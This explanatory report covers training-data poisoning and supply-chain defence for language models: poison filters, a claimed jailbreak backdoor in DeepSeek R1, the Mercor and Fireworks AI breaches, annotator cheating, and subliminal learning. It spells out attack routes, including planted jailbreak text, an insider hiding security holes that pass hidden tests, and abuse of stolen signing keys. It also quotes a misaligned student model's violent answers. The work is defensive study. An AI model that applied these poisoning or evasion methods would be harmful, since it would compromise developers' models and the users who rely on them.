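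An attacker can also test drafts against published filters. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, but the comments' survival did not improve significantly. Those filters judged the quality of whole pages, so the test is weak evidence of how revision would work against a filter that looks for poison.

The filters that have been measured catch less than 99.9 percent of poisoned examples. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for data that combines images and text. Across 19 poisoned datasets, it caught an average of 98.4 percent of the poison and wrongly flagged 5.4 percent of the clean examples. The next best filter caught 46.9 percent and flagged 23 percent. If TraceGuard's averages held for web text, an attacker would need about 16,000 documents, and the developer would lose 5.4 trillion harmless tokens.

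A developer would also struggle to confirm that a filter was this accurate. Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting known malicious samples to check that nobody has tampered with a filter, and the same method could measure how much poison the filter catches. To be 95 percent confident of a 99.9 percent catch rate, the developer would have to plant about 3,000 samples and see the filter catch every one. The result would hold only for the kinds of poison the developer had thought to plant.

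### Did planted text affect DeepSeek R1?

Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks of this kind are already happening, and give one example. They say a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, by placing malicious text in public code repositories that the model trained on. Their source is *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), a blog post for 0DIN, a programme that rewards people for finding flaws in AI systems.

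Pliny the Liberator had published a collection of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, on GitHub. In January 2025, a short prompt that referred to Pliny's work got R1 to drop its restrictions. Figueroa and Pliny say the prompt worked without a live internet connection, and they conclude that R1 must have learned the jailbreaks in training. They also cite a July 2024 prediction that planted text would take about six months to show up in new models.

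This evidence is weak. The post reports no inspection of DeepSeek's training data, no success rate and no comparison with other prompts. If R1 would have complied with a similar prompt that named somebody else, or nobody, the repository may have had nothing to do with the result. The confirmation that the post lists is Figueroa's own tweet about the result. The timing fits the prediction, but it would fit equally well for anything else that was online in mid-2024.

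Live web search could also explain the result. The Stack, a technology news site, reported a similar claim by Pliny the Liberator about Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. Pliny said that model's search tool fetched text that Pliny had put online months earlier. Planted text can work this way without any training, because the model reads it while answering. Figueroa and Pliny rule out web search for R1 but don't explain how they checked. Since R1's weights are public, other researchers could run the model offline and try the prompt with different names.

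R1 quite plausibly trained on the repository, because developers collect a lot of public code. But it may have learned about Pliny's jailbreaks as it learned about any other subject, and imitated them when a user asked. That would be a safety failure, but not a hidden backdoor that an attacker planted. Banerjee and Aarne are wrong to present the case as an established attack, though it is reasonable to suspect one.

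### Trusted sites and repeated claims

A developer can decide which sites to trust instead of inspecting the text. The NSA and its partners call such choices "ad-hoc and insufficient". One problem is that a site's owner often doesn't write everything on it. GitHub is reputable but hosts code from anyone who opens an account, and a respected newspaper may have an open comment section. A short list of carefully moderated sites would also leave the developer with very little data. Wikipedia, for instance, supplies only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3.

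Graf and colleagues suggest judging parts of a page separately. Developers could strip out comments before extracting the text, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They could also compare successive crawls of a page and treat newly added comments as riskier. These measures take fewer resources than a filter that has to recognise poisoned text, and they work even when the planted text looks harmless. But they would remove useful discussions, and they don't help if the attacker owns the site.

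The NSA and its partners prefer consensus, which means accepting something only if many different websites carry it. Their example is a captioned picture. If one site labels a photo of a stop sign "speed limit" and fifty others label it "stop sign", the developer can discard the "speed limit" label. An attacker would have to control many sites to get a false label accepted.

Consensus is harder to apply to ordinary text. Software would have to recognise the same claim in different words. A strict rule would remove the gibberish documents, but it would also remove most essays, stories and programs, because they appear only once. Developers also delete repeated text to avoid training on it many times, so they would have to count the copies before deleting them.

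The sites also have to be independent, and often they aren't. Many newspapers print the same agency report, and one person can use software to post the same claim in thousands of comment sections. A rule requiring 20 sites would not stop someone who had already reached 250. The malicious-command attack worked best with a very large number of documents that stated the same false rule in different styles. If an attacker spread those documents across enough websites, they would look like a consensus.

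The NSA and its partners advise organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it until better ways of establishing trust exist. Developers of large language models would find that very hard. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97 percent of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in FineWeb.

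## The 2026 breaches at Mercor and Fireworks AI

Data from a partner avoids one problem of the open web, because a supplier under contract has a known identity and can sign what it delivers. The developer can also require an authenticated channel, a connection on which both sides prove who they are before any data moves. But outsiders can still break into the computers where the supplier keeps its data, and the supplier depends on other companies' software and servers. In 2026, intruders broke into two companies that handle training data for AI developers, Mercor in the spring and Fireworks AI in October. The published accounts of both breaches describe theft, and none reports that anyone altered training data.

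### Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to produce post-training data. Its customers have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The attack on Mercor began when a hacking group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a widely used security scanner, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). This gave the group the login details of a maintainer of LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. On 27 March 2026, the group used that login to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. The malware in version 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded the library, and the malware in version 1.82.8 ran whenever any Python program started. Both versions searched the computer for passwords and cloud credentials and sent them to the attackers' server.

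The malicious versions stayed up for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM had 97 million downloads a month, or roughly 90,000 every 40 minutes on average, though many of those would have been of older versions. Comparing the files with PyPI's own hashes would not have helped, because the attackers had published them through the maintainer's real account. A company that had already pinned a version and recorded its hash would have been safe.

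Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected and said that outside investigators were examining the breach. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that the extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. It wasn't clear how the gang had got it. The Next Web breaks the total down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people, and one of those affected sued Mercor on 1 April.

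The theft could have included customers' datasets even though those three items already add up to slightly more than four terabytes, because text takes up very little space. Ten thousand programming problems with solutions might come to 50 megabytes, too little to change a rounded total. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that the thieves had obtained some customers' datasets and details of their secret projects.

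Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects, and Google was reportedly assessing the damage. Anthropic had made no public comment by 4 April. The labs were reportedly worried that a competitor could learn from Mercor's files how a lab selects its data, what instructions it gives its data labellers, and how it plans to train its models.

The absence of reported tampering is only weak evidence that Mercor's data stayed intact. Both articles appeared within about a week of the malicious releases, when the investigation had barely started. Someone who wanted to poison a model would also keep quiet, unlike a gang that wants a ransom and has to announce what it took. Neither article covers whether any of the stolen credentials allowed the holder to change finished datasets as well as read them, which is the important question for training data.

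Theft can also make later tampering easier. An attacker who has read a lab's labelling instructions can write poisoned examples that follow them exactly.

### Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for other companies and trains models on their data, so data mostly flows from the customer to Fireworks. The customer still has to trust Fireworks to keep a dataset unchanged until the training run.

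On 6 October 2026, Fireworks found that somebody was using its internal credentials. The company said in its first bulletin that the intruder had reached keys and tokens that some customers stored for evaluation jobs (summarised in David, *Fireworks AI Breach*, 2026). At that point it had no evidence that anyone had touched customers' datasets. On 9 November it revised this, saying that the breach had also affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts (Bloomberg, in Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026).

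By then, a second intrusion had occurred. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, quotes Fireworks as saying that attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted its research machines. On 24 October they used this access to run their own program on the machines, and more customer data was exposed. Fireworks linked the attacks to criminals who steal access to AI models and resell it.

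Uber had created a cloud storage account for Fireworks to work in. On 7 October, someone opened it with Fireworks' credentials and took the driver's licence details of 149,346 people. Uber's security systems raised no alert because the credentials were valid, according to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026). An authenticated channel has the same weakness, because it establishes only that the other side holds the right key, which could be stolen.

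The damage spread further at Cursor, which makes a programming tool with a built-in AI agent. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks. The key gave access to a storage bucket (an online folder for large amounts of data) containing coding-agent traces, records of what users and the agent did in a session. Cursor had permission to train models on the traces. It had tried to remove passwords and keys from them, but missed a few.

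The attacker used those leftover credentials to get into some of the online tools Cursor's staff used, and found more credentials there. One of them gave access to the cache from which Cursor's users download extensions for its programming tool. On 29 October, the attacker put malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache. They stayed there for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received one.

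The Fireworks incident included tampering with software but, as far as anyone has reported, not with training data. The stolen key could not be used to alter Cursor's traces because it gave only read access to the bucket. According to the public statements, intruders gained access to the datasets stored at Fireworks itself, but it is unclear from those statements whether they could have changed them. David also points out that none of the companies has confirmed in its statements that a single intrusion caused the incidents at Uber, Cursor and Notion, a third affected customer.

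### How an authenticated delivery works

A supplier and a lab can arrange deliveries so that a stolen password isn't enough to slip altered data into training. The arrangement combines an authenticated channel with a signed manifest, and it works roughly like this:

1. When they sign the contract, the supplier gives the lab its public signing key. It does this in person or on a video call, so that someone who later breaks into the delivery system can't substitute a different key.
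2. As the supplier's software creates each data file, it computes the file's hash. When the batch is complete, the software writes a manifest with the name, size and hash of every file, the batch number, the date and the name of the lab.
3. A separate computer signs the manifest. The private key stays on that computer, and the accounts that upload and store data have no access to it.
4. The supplier's and the lab's computers connect and prove their identities to each other. The usual method is mutual TLS, a stricter version of the encryption used for websites. On most websites only the server has to prove its identity, but here both sides do.
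5. The lab downloads the batch into a quarantine area that no training job can read. It checks the signature with the public key from step 1, then hashes every file and compares the results with the manifest. It rejects the batch if any file is missing, altered or absent from the list.
6. Finally, the lab compares the contents with what it ordered, such as the number of problems, the programming language and the file format. It also checks that the batch number is new.

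Mutual TLS protects the data only while it travels between the two computers. Checking the signature reveals any change made after signing, even if the files sat in storage for weeks. A lab that relied on mutual TLS alone could not detect a change made in the supplier's bucket the night before the download.

If every check passes, the lab can conclude that these are the files that someone with access to the supplier's signing key approved.

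### Three attackers and one delivery

Suppose the supplier's workers finish the ten thousand programming problems on Monday. The supplier hashes the files, signs the manifest and uploads everything to a storage bucket that evening, and the lab downloads it on Wednesday. An attacker wants to replace twenty of the solutions with versions that contain a security hole.

An attacker on the network, such as one who controls a router between the two companies, can't change the files undetected. TLS attaches a code to each piece of data, computed with a secret that only the two ends share, so the lab's computer detects any change and drops the connection. Even if the attacker tricked the lab into connecting to a fake server, the files would still have to match the signed manifest. The attacker can block the delivery, but the lab will notice that it hasn't arrived.

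An attacker with a stolen password for the storage bucket has a better chance. On Tuesday, they replace the twenty solutions. The channel gives no protection, because the files were altered before they entered it. But when the lab hashes the files, only those twenty fail to match the manifest. The attacker could put new hashes in the manifest, but then the signature would fail. They could also swap the whole delivery for an older one with a genuine signature, so the lab also checks the batch number.

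All of this depends on where the supplier keeps its private key. Suppliers may be tempted to put it in an environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it starts, on the server that uploads the data, so that the upload script can sign each batch automatically. The LiteLLM malware collected environment variables, and the first intruder at Fireworks reached them too. An attacker who found the signing key there could alter the files, write a new manifest and sign it, and the lab would accept the delivery.

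Many companies keep important keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs whatever it receives but never reveals the key. An attacker who controls the server can't steal the key but can still send the module a false manifest to sign, so a person should also approve each batch on a computer that the upload system can't reach.

The malicious Claude Code extension is a real example of an attack on storage. Cursor copied its extensions from the Open VSX marketplace, which never held the bad version. The attacker changed only Cursor's copy. If Anthropic had signed the extension and each user's computer had checked the signature before installing it, the altered copy would have failed the check, since there is no evidence that the attacker had Anthropic's signing key. The attack didn't affect Cursor's own application, which the company releases from a separate system that the attacker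 never accessed. The keys that sign the application's releases weren't exposed either.

The third attacker gets into the annotation tool, the program the supplier's workers use to write and label the data. They change the twenty solutions on Monday afternoon, just as the workers save them, so the supplier hashes and signs the altered versions. On Wednesday the batch passes every check, including the last one, because it has the right number of problems in the right language.

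A malicious software library could put an attacker in this position if the annotation tool loaded it. The bad versions of LiteLLM stole credentials. The Next Web doesn't mention them altering data, but malware that can read everything on a server can often change things too.

Hashing answers earlier makes this attack harder. The tool could compute a hash when a worker presses "submit" and send it to a log on another system, which would expose any later change in the supplier's database. An attacker who controlled the tool could still alter the answer before the hash was computed. To catch that, the supplier could show workers some of their old answers on a different system and ask whether they recognise them. This assumes that the worker wrote the answer in good faith, which no signature can establish.

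### What a stolen credential can open

Both breaches involved stolen credentials, so it matters how much access each credential gives. Fireworks' credentials opened only the storage account that Uber had created for it. This kept the breach from spreading to other Uber systems, although the account held the licence details of nearly 150,000 people.

Cursor's key was also narrow. It gave read-only access to one bucket, and fewer than 0.05 percent of users had traces exposed. The attack spread because a few of those traces contained credentials for other systems. Read-only access stops an attacker from altering the data, but not from using the passwords in it. A company that shares logs with a partner therefore has to search them very thoroughly for passwords and keys first, since credentials belonging to fewer than one in 10,000 of Cursor's customers were enough to start the chain.

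The safest course is for the partner to hold less data. Most of the exposed traces dated from 2025, so they had been in the bucket for many months. If Cursor had deleted them once Fireworks was finished with them, the thief would have found far fewer. David recommends sending vendors the minimum data and restricting each key to the vendor's own network. Cursor has since restricted its service providers' keys this way where possible, so that a thief can't use a stolen key from another network.

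When a supplier delivers training data, its upload account should be able to add files but not overwrite or delete them, and the lab's download account should only be able to read them. An attacker who stole the upload password could then add files to a delivery, but the lab would reject them because they wouldn't be in the signed manifest. The attacker would need an administrator's password to change a file already in the bucket.

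### After a partner is breached

The first step is to revoke the partner's access quickly. Fireworks told Uber about the stolen credentials on 9 October, two days after the thief had used them, and Uber then cut the connection. At Cursor, deactivating the first key was not enough because the attacker had already collected others. The company eventually replaced every credential in use across its internal systems, including those with no sign of exposure.

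A stolen signing key is harder to deal with than a stolen password because, after the lab stops accepting the key, it still has to decide what to do about all the deliveries already signed with it. The lab can't rely on the date in a manifest, since a thief can sign a false manifest today and date it last year. It needs its own record of when each manifest arrived, stored where the supplier can't edit it. Anything received before the earliest possible date of the theft is still as trustworthy as it was. The supplier has to check everything received from that date onward against its own records and sign it again with a new key.

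The suspect period can start well before anyone notices the breach and last much longer than the original attack. PyPI hosted the bad LiteLLM versions for less than an hour, but the stolen credentials kept working until their owners replaced them. For Mercor's customers, the suspect period would run from 27 March until Mercor had changed the last exposed credential, and it would start earlier if investigators found another way in.

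Partners also tend to learn the extent of a breach slowly. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that Fireworks contacted Notion, which makes workplace software, on 2 November, nine days after the second intrusion. At the time, the exposed data appeared to be synthetic test data with no customer information. Notion still disconnected its systems from Fireworks the next morning and deleted all its data there the day after. On 6 November Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved, and two days later Notion found customers' chat transcripts in the dataset. A lab in the same position shouldn't resume deliveries based only on a partner's first statement that datasets were unaffected.

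Deleting data from a partner's systems prevents further theft, but it can also destroy evidence. A lab that wants to know whether anyone altered its datasets should first save the file hashes and a copy of the access logs. The logs are the best evidence for telling theft from tampering, provided they record file changes as well as downloads and the attacker couldn't edit them.

The logs usually belong to the partner, so the lab needs a contract that entitles it to see them. The contract should include audit rights, which let the lab or an outside firm inspect the partner's systems and read the full investigation report. Without these rights, the lab has only public statements and whatever the partner chooses to share. The contract should also cover the partner's suppliers. The second intrusion at Fireworks came through its cloud provider, and the one at Mercor came through a library whose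 maintainer had lost a password because of a security scanner. No lab could inspect that whole chain, and a certificate of good security practice from the partner wouldn't cover it either.

While the investigation continues, the lab can stop accepting new data, as Meta did. Fireworks similarly paused customers' self-service uploads and downloads of training datasets, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews (杨, 2026). A pause only covers new data, so the lab also has to check past deliveries.

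If the supplier has a backup from before the suspect period, on a system that the attacker couldn't reach, the lab can easily check for tampering by hashing its copy of every file and comparing the hashes with those of the backup. Even for ten thousand files, this takes a computer minutes at most. The comparison would reveal changes made in the storage bucket, even if the attacker had stolen the signing key. It would reveal changes made in the annotation tool only if the original answers were backed up before the attacker altered them.

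Work done during the suspect period has no earlier copy, so somebody has to read it. If *k* of the *N* solutions in a batch are bad, and reviewers read *n* of them chosen at random, the chance that they come across at least one bad solution is about:

*P*(at least one) ≈ 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*

If 20 of 10,000 solutions are bad, reviewers who read 500 have a 64 percent chance of reading at least one of them. To reach 95 percent, they would have to read about 1,400, which would take 117 hours at five minutes each. They would also have to recognise the security hole, which a competent attacker would have disguised as an ordinary mistake. For a batch of this size, it may be cheaper to throw the work away and pay for it again.

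A lab loses that option once it has trained a model on the batch. It can test the model for insecure code, but the tests may never include the trigger, and removing the twenty solutions from the dataset doesn't change a model that has already been trained on them. To be sure of removing their influence, the lab would have to go back to a version of the model from before it saw the batch and repeat the training from there.

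## Paid human data and the question of who wrote it

A delivery can be intact and correctly signed without being what the supplier sold. Suppose a lab pays for ten thousand programming problems with solutions by experienced engineers. If one of the engineers gets a chatbot to write their solutions, or rents their account to a stranger, the files still match the signed manifest. The supplier may not know, since it hires most of its contributors online.

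### Spam and rented accounts at Scale AI

Scale AI pays freelancers to write and rank training data through platforms such as Outlier and Remotasks. In 2025, the business magazine *Inc.* obtained internal documents about a Scale programme called "Bulba Experts", in which specialists were supposed to help train Google's models. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore's summary of the investigation, reports that contributors flooded the programme with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. The documents mention gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes".

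Some customers wanted people with particular degrees, but a former manager at Remotasks said nobody verified the degrees. Many spammers still got paid, and some of those Scale removed came back using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had safeguards to remove spam "before anything goes to customers". The documents describe what contributors submitted to Scale, so they don't show whether Scale removed the spam before delivery. Landymore gives no figure for how much of the spam reached Google.

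Other contributors work under somebody else's name. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, a reporter posing as a Spanish resident called Bartolome joined a WhatsApp group that traded in Outlier accounts. A man with a Kenyan phone number began opening an account in Bartolome's name. To appear to be in Spain, he used a residential proxy, which sends internet traffic through a home connection. Platforms can easily recognise commercial VPN addresses, but a residential proxy's address looks like an ordinary household's. The reporter stopped when Outlier asked for photo ID, so the experiment doesn't show whether the account would have been approved.

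The size of this market is uncertain. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* counts at least 100 Facebook groups that offered accounts for sale, but some sellers are scammers. When AlgorithmWatch's reporter tried to buy an account, the seller took $100 and delivered nothing. But several workers in Kenya said they had worked on other people's accounts, and one supplied screenshots from an Italian account.

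Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it looks for suspicious behaviour. It did not directly say whether it could be certain that the person who signed up did the work. Its checks do catch some people, since one organiser complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, reports that Scale also kept confidential training materials in Google Docs that anyone could open, and some that anyone could edit. An outsider who could edit a project's instructions could change what hundreds of honest contributors wrote without editing the data itself.

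### How human data becomes model output

*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) found that companies supplying OpenAI with contractors had fired several of them for using AI. Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, which hackers had breached earlier in the year. Mercor replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

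The working conditions make it tempting for paid writers to use chatbots. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature about Mercor and its competitors, describes a retail specialist whose job was to write problems that AI models couldn't solve. Her time limit fell from eight hours per task to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her problems so that the models would fail to solve them. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the text sounded like AI and, if it did, to make it sound more human.

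*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which 34 percent of participants on Prolific, a site where researchers recruit people for paid studies, said they had used language models to answer open-ended questions. A 2023 estimate was 30 to 40 percent. The rate may differ among specialists who produce training data, because they have more to lose if caught but also face longer and harder tasks.

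Velutharambath's team also surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from paid contributors, 44 had noticed model output among them. Six of the 44 had left some of it in their data without any special treatment. (Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in the survey.)

When a contributor secretly uses a chatbot, the lab records synthetic text as human work from a partner. It doesn't know which model wrote the text or what prompts the contributor used, and it has no reason to run the checks it would use for synthetic data. This matters even if every answer is correct, because a model can pass on unwanted traits to a model trained on its output, through text that looks harmless.

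### Identity and credential checks

Suppliers typically verify a contributor's identity by comparing a photo ID with a live video of the person's face. Mercor also runs a background check and uses an AI interviewer to ask about the applicant's CV. These checks can stop someone from inventing a person or opening several accounts under one name. They are much weaker against rented accounts, because the real owner can pass the check and then hand over the password. Repeating the face check during the work makes renting harder, but an owner who gets a share of the pay can come back to take it. Outlier's statement doesn't include an error rate for its checks.

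Credentials matter too, because people may overstate their expertise. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers paid people to work out whether "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers had to disregard the work of 23 of their 41 online workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $41 to $93. Local students were right 80.8 percent of the time, more often than the online workers who called themselves experts in English. Checking a degree with the university would expose a false claim, but it wouldn't show that the degree holder did the work.

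### Hidden test questions

Suppliers can mix questions with known answers into the ordinary work. A contributor who gets one wrong probably isn't paying attention. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) created its questions by having people label a set of quotations, then choosing four on which the labels agreed very strongly.

Suppose 5 percent of a supplier's 1,000 contributors cheat, and each task has a 10 percent chance of being a hidden test that exposes cheating. The chance that a cheat is still undetected after *n* tasks is:

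*P*(undetected) = 0.9^*n*

The supplier is more likely than not to catch a cheat by the seventh task. Catching one takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 tasks, nine of ordinary work and then the test. But about 12 percent of cheats get through 20 tasks undetected, and 1 percent get through 44.

The 50 cheats would therefore deliver about 450 bad answers. If each honest contributor completed 90 ordinary tasks, bad answers would make up about 0.5 percent of the data, compared with 5 percent without tests. The supplier could then delete those 450 too, if it had recorded who wrote each answer. A cheat who returned with a new account would deliver another nine bad answers on average.

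This calculation assumes that cheats always fail the tests. Someone who clicks at random will fail many of them, but a chatbot can answer most questions that have a clear right answer. If a contributor fails only a fraction *f* of the tests, the average becomes:

average tasks before detection = 1 ÷ (0.1 × *f*)

The failure rates below are only illustrative.

| Contributor | Share of hidden tests failed | Average tasks before detection |
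|---|---|---|
| Writes nonsense | 100% | 10 |
| Guesses between two options | 50% | 20 |
| Copies from a good chatbot | 5% | 200 |
| Deliberate attacker who answers tests well | 0% | Never detected |

An honest but tired person might also fail 5 percent of the tests. The supplier then couldn't use scores to tell that person from the chatbot user, and removing people after one mistake would remove both at the same rate.

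### Agreement between annotators

A supplier can also give the same item to several annotators, the people who label or rank data, and keep the majority's answer. The supplier then suspects anyone who often disagrees with the others. This works well against random answers, but it can favour people who use chatbots.

In *TaP* (2025), people and language models compared pairs of answers to 300 prompts. The people agreed with each other nearly 80 percent of the time, and the models more than 90 percent. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 165 online workers with language models on labelling tasks from published research. The models agreed with the original human labels about as well as people agreed with one another, while the online workers agreed with those labels less. A worker who copied a model's answers would probably have looked more reliable than one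 who didn't.

The majority answer is only useful if the annotators work independently. If a third of them used the same chatbot for every item, and the supplier assigned three annotators to each item at random, at least two of the three would be using it on 26 percent of the items. The majority answer on those items would come from the chatbot, but the records would show it as agreement between people.

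Long answers are harder to compare. Two good engineers can solve the same programming problem with very different code, so differences between their solutions mean little. Paying three people to write each solution would also triple the cost.

### Writing records and AI detectors

A supplier can record both an answer and how the contributor produced it. People usually pause, delete words and go back when they write, while text pasted from a chatbot appears all at once. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), a summary of reporting by Reuters, describes allegations that Outlier monitors its workers with up to 19 trackers, which record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers found that the recording could be turned into a video of a whole work session.

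A contributor can get around this by reading a chatbot's answer off a phone and typing it in, with a few corrections for show. The retail specialist switched the software off. But gaps in the record don't prove cheating. 凤凰网 also describes a television writer at Mercor who turned off the same program while reading instructions. He wasn't paid for that time, but he looked faster and was less likely to lose his place on the project.

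Making it harder to paste text seems to help somewhat. *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026) blocked pasting and asked participants to promise not to use chatbots, and it cites earlier work in which these measures halved suspected use. The other half remained, along with any use that nobody suspected.

Recording everything may also be illegal in Europe. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, the European privacy group noyb argues that Outlier's tracking and face checks violate workers' right to data protection. The group filed five complaints in October 2026. Scale rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. Popular AI (2026) noted a week later, in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, that regulators had not established any wrongdoing.

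AI detectors use only the wording of the finished text to estimate whether a model wrote it. Scale's supervisors were once advised to run submissions through a detector called ZeroGPT. By 2026, according to Cox, instructions for people who reviewed other contractors' work for OpenAI banned such tools as unreliable. Reviewers were to look instead for an overall pattern, such as repetitive wording and very fast work, and not to tell the contributor what had made them suspicious.

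Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell human answers from AI-assisted ones in this kind of work. Detectors do much worse on paraphrased text and on text unlike their training data. Contributors at Mercor and similar companies sometimes have to write out their reasoning the way a chatbot does, so an AI-like style in those answers is no evidence that AI was used.

Human judgement also produces many false alarms. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), raters wrongly marked about one in five human comments as AI-generated. At that rate, reviewers who judged one answer from each of the 1,000 contributors in the earlier example would accuse about 190 of the 950 honest contributors. Even if they also caught all 50 cheats, about four in five of the accused would be innocent. Reviewers who look at a contributor's whole record should do better, but a supplier that fires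 people over a single answer will lose many honest contributors.

### An attacker who does good work

Most people who cheat want to be paid for less effort, but some want to damage the model. One contractor told Cox that they sometimes tried to sabotage training by choosing the worst response. Someone who did this often would fail hidden tests and disagree with other annotators, so a supplier could catch them fairly easily.

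A more careful attacker would do honest work nearly all the time. Suppose one of the engineers writing the programming problems completes 1,000 tasks and leaves a security hole in 20 of the solutions. About 100 of the tasks are hidden tests, in which software runs the engineer's program and compares its output with the known answer. The 20 flawed programs still give the right output, so the attacker passes every test even if some of those programs were written for hidden tests, and adding more tests of this kind wouldn't help.

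The supplier would have to look for the security holes directly, by having experts read a random sample of the solutions, as a lab might after a breach. If the experts read a tenth of the engineer's work and recognised half of the holes they saw, they would have a 36 percent chance of missing all 20 holes.

Agreement checks give better protection when workers choose between answers than when they write solutions. If the supplier assigned three accounts to each item at random, an attacker who controlled 40 of 1,000 accounts would have a majority on only about one item in 200. An attacker who wrote the solutions would not need a majority, because no other accounts would be voting on them.

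The other checks don't help much either, because the attacker can be a qualified engineer who works under their own name and writes every line without a chatbot. A verified identity is still useful if somebody later finds one of the bad solutions. If the supplier has recorded who wrote each item and shares those records, the lab can set aside the engineer's other 999 tasks and have experts read them before it trains on any more of them.

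## Synthetic data and the subliminal learning experiments

A developer that generates its own training data knows that one program, the generator, produced every line, and it can keep a copy of that program and run it again. But the generator may also pass on things the developer didn't intend. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a language model can pass its traits to another model through data that seems unrelated to those traits, such as lists of numbers. They called this subliminal learning. *Nature* published the study in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

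### Numbers from a model that loves owls

Graphcore Research's *Subliminal Learning* describes how Cloud's team studied distillation, in which developers train one model (the student) to imitate the output of another (the teacher), often to get a cheaper model. The team turned GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, into a teacher by adding a system prompt, a standing instruction that a model receives before each conversation. In it, they told the model that it loved owls. They then had the teacher continue short lists of numbers, and kept only answers made up of one to ten whole numbers below 1,000. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these answers, without the system prompt, and asked it about its favourite animal in many different ways.

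The student named the teacher's favourite more than 60 percent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite named it 12 percent of the time, so training on lists of numbers alone wasn't enough to produce the preference. The team found the effect for several animals and trees, and when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

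Cloud's team also used a misaligned teacher that gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but the student still gave malicious answers. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it proposed eliminating humanity, and it advised a user who was fed up with their husband to murder him in his sleep (Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* quotes both answers). These are the most striking examples and don't show how often the student answered this way. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* adds that training on a misaligned teacher's reasoning had the same effect, while students of aligned teachers stayed aligned.

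Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American that the filtering may have missed some references to the teacher's traits. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers couldn't pick out those associated with a trait "better than chance". A later replication, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), supports Cloud. A simple classifier scored 0.53 at telling a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

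But the signal is sometimes less well hidden. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. These lists still passed on 40 to 92 percent of the effect in models with 160 million parameters, and 5 to 36 percent in models with a billion. A statistical test could look for a slight skew in number frequencies, but a filter that searches for references to owls won't find it.

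### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and somebody then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. For any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about *J*Δ_T, where *J* is a table of how strongly each output depends on each weight. If one step of training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, it changes the student's weights by:

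Δ_S = *η* *J*ᵀ*J* Δ_T

Here *η* is a small positive number, the step size. Multiplying the two changes together shows whether they point the same way:

Δ_T · Δ_S = *η* |*J*Δ_T|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so imitation never pushes the student in the opposite direction from the teacher. Whenever their outputs differ, it pushes the student at least partly in the teacher's direction. The argument holds whatever the input is about, so a list of numbers can have this effect just as a question about owls can.

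The theorem covers only one small gradient step and doesn't predict how much of a trait the student acquires. It also assumes that the teacher's weights were changed, whereas the owl teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its system prompt.

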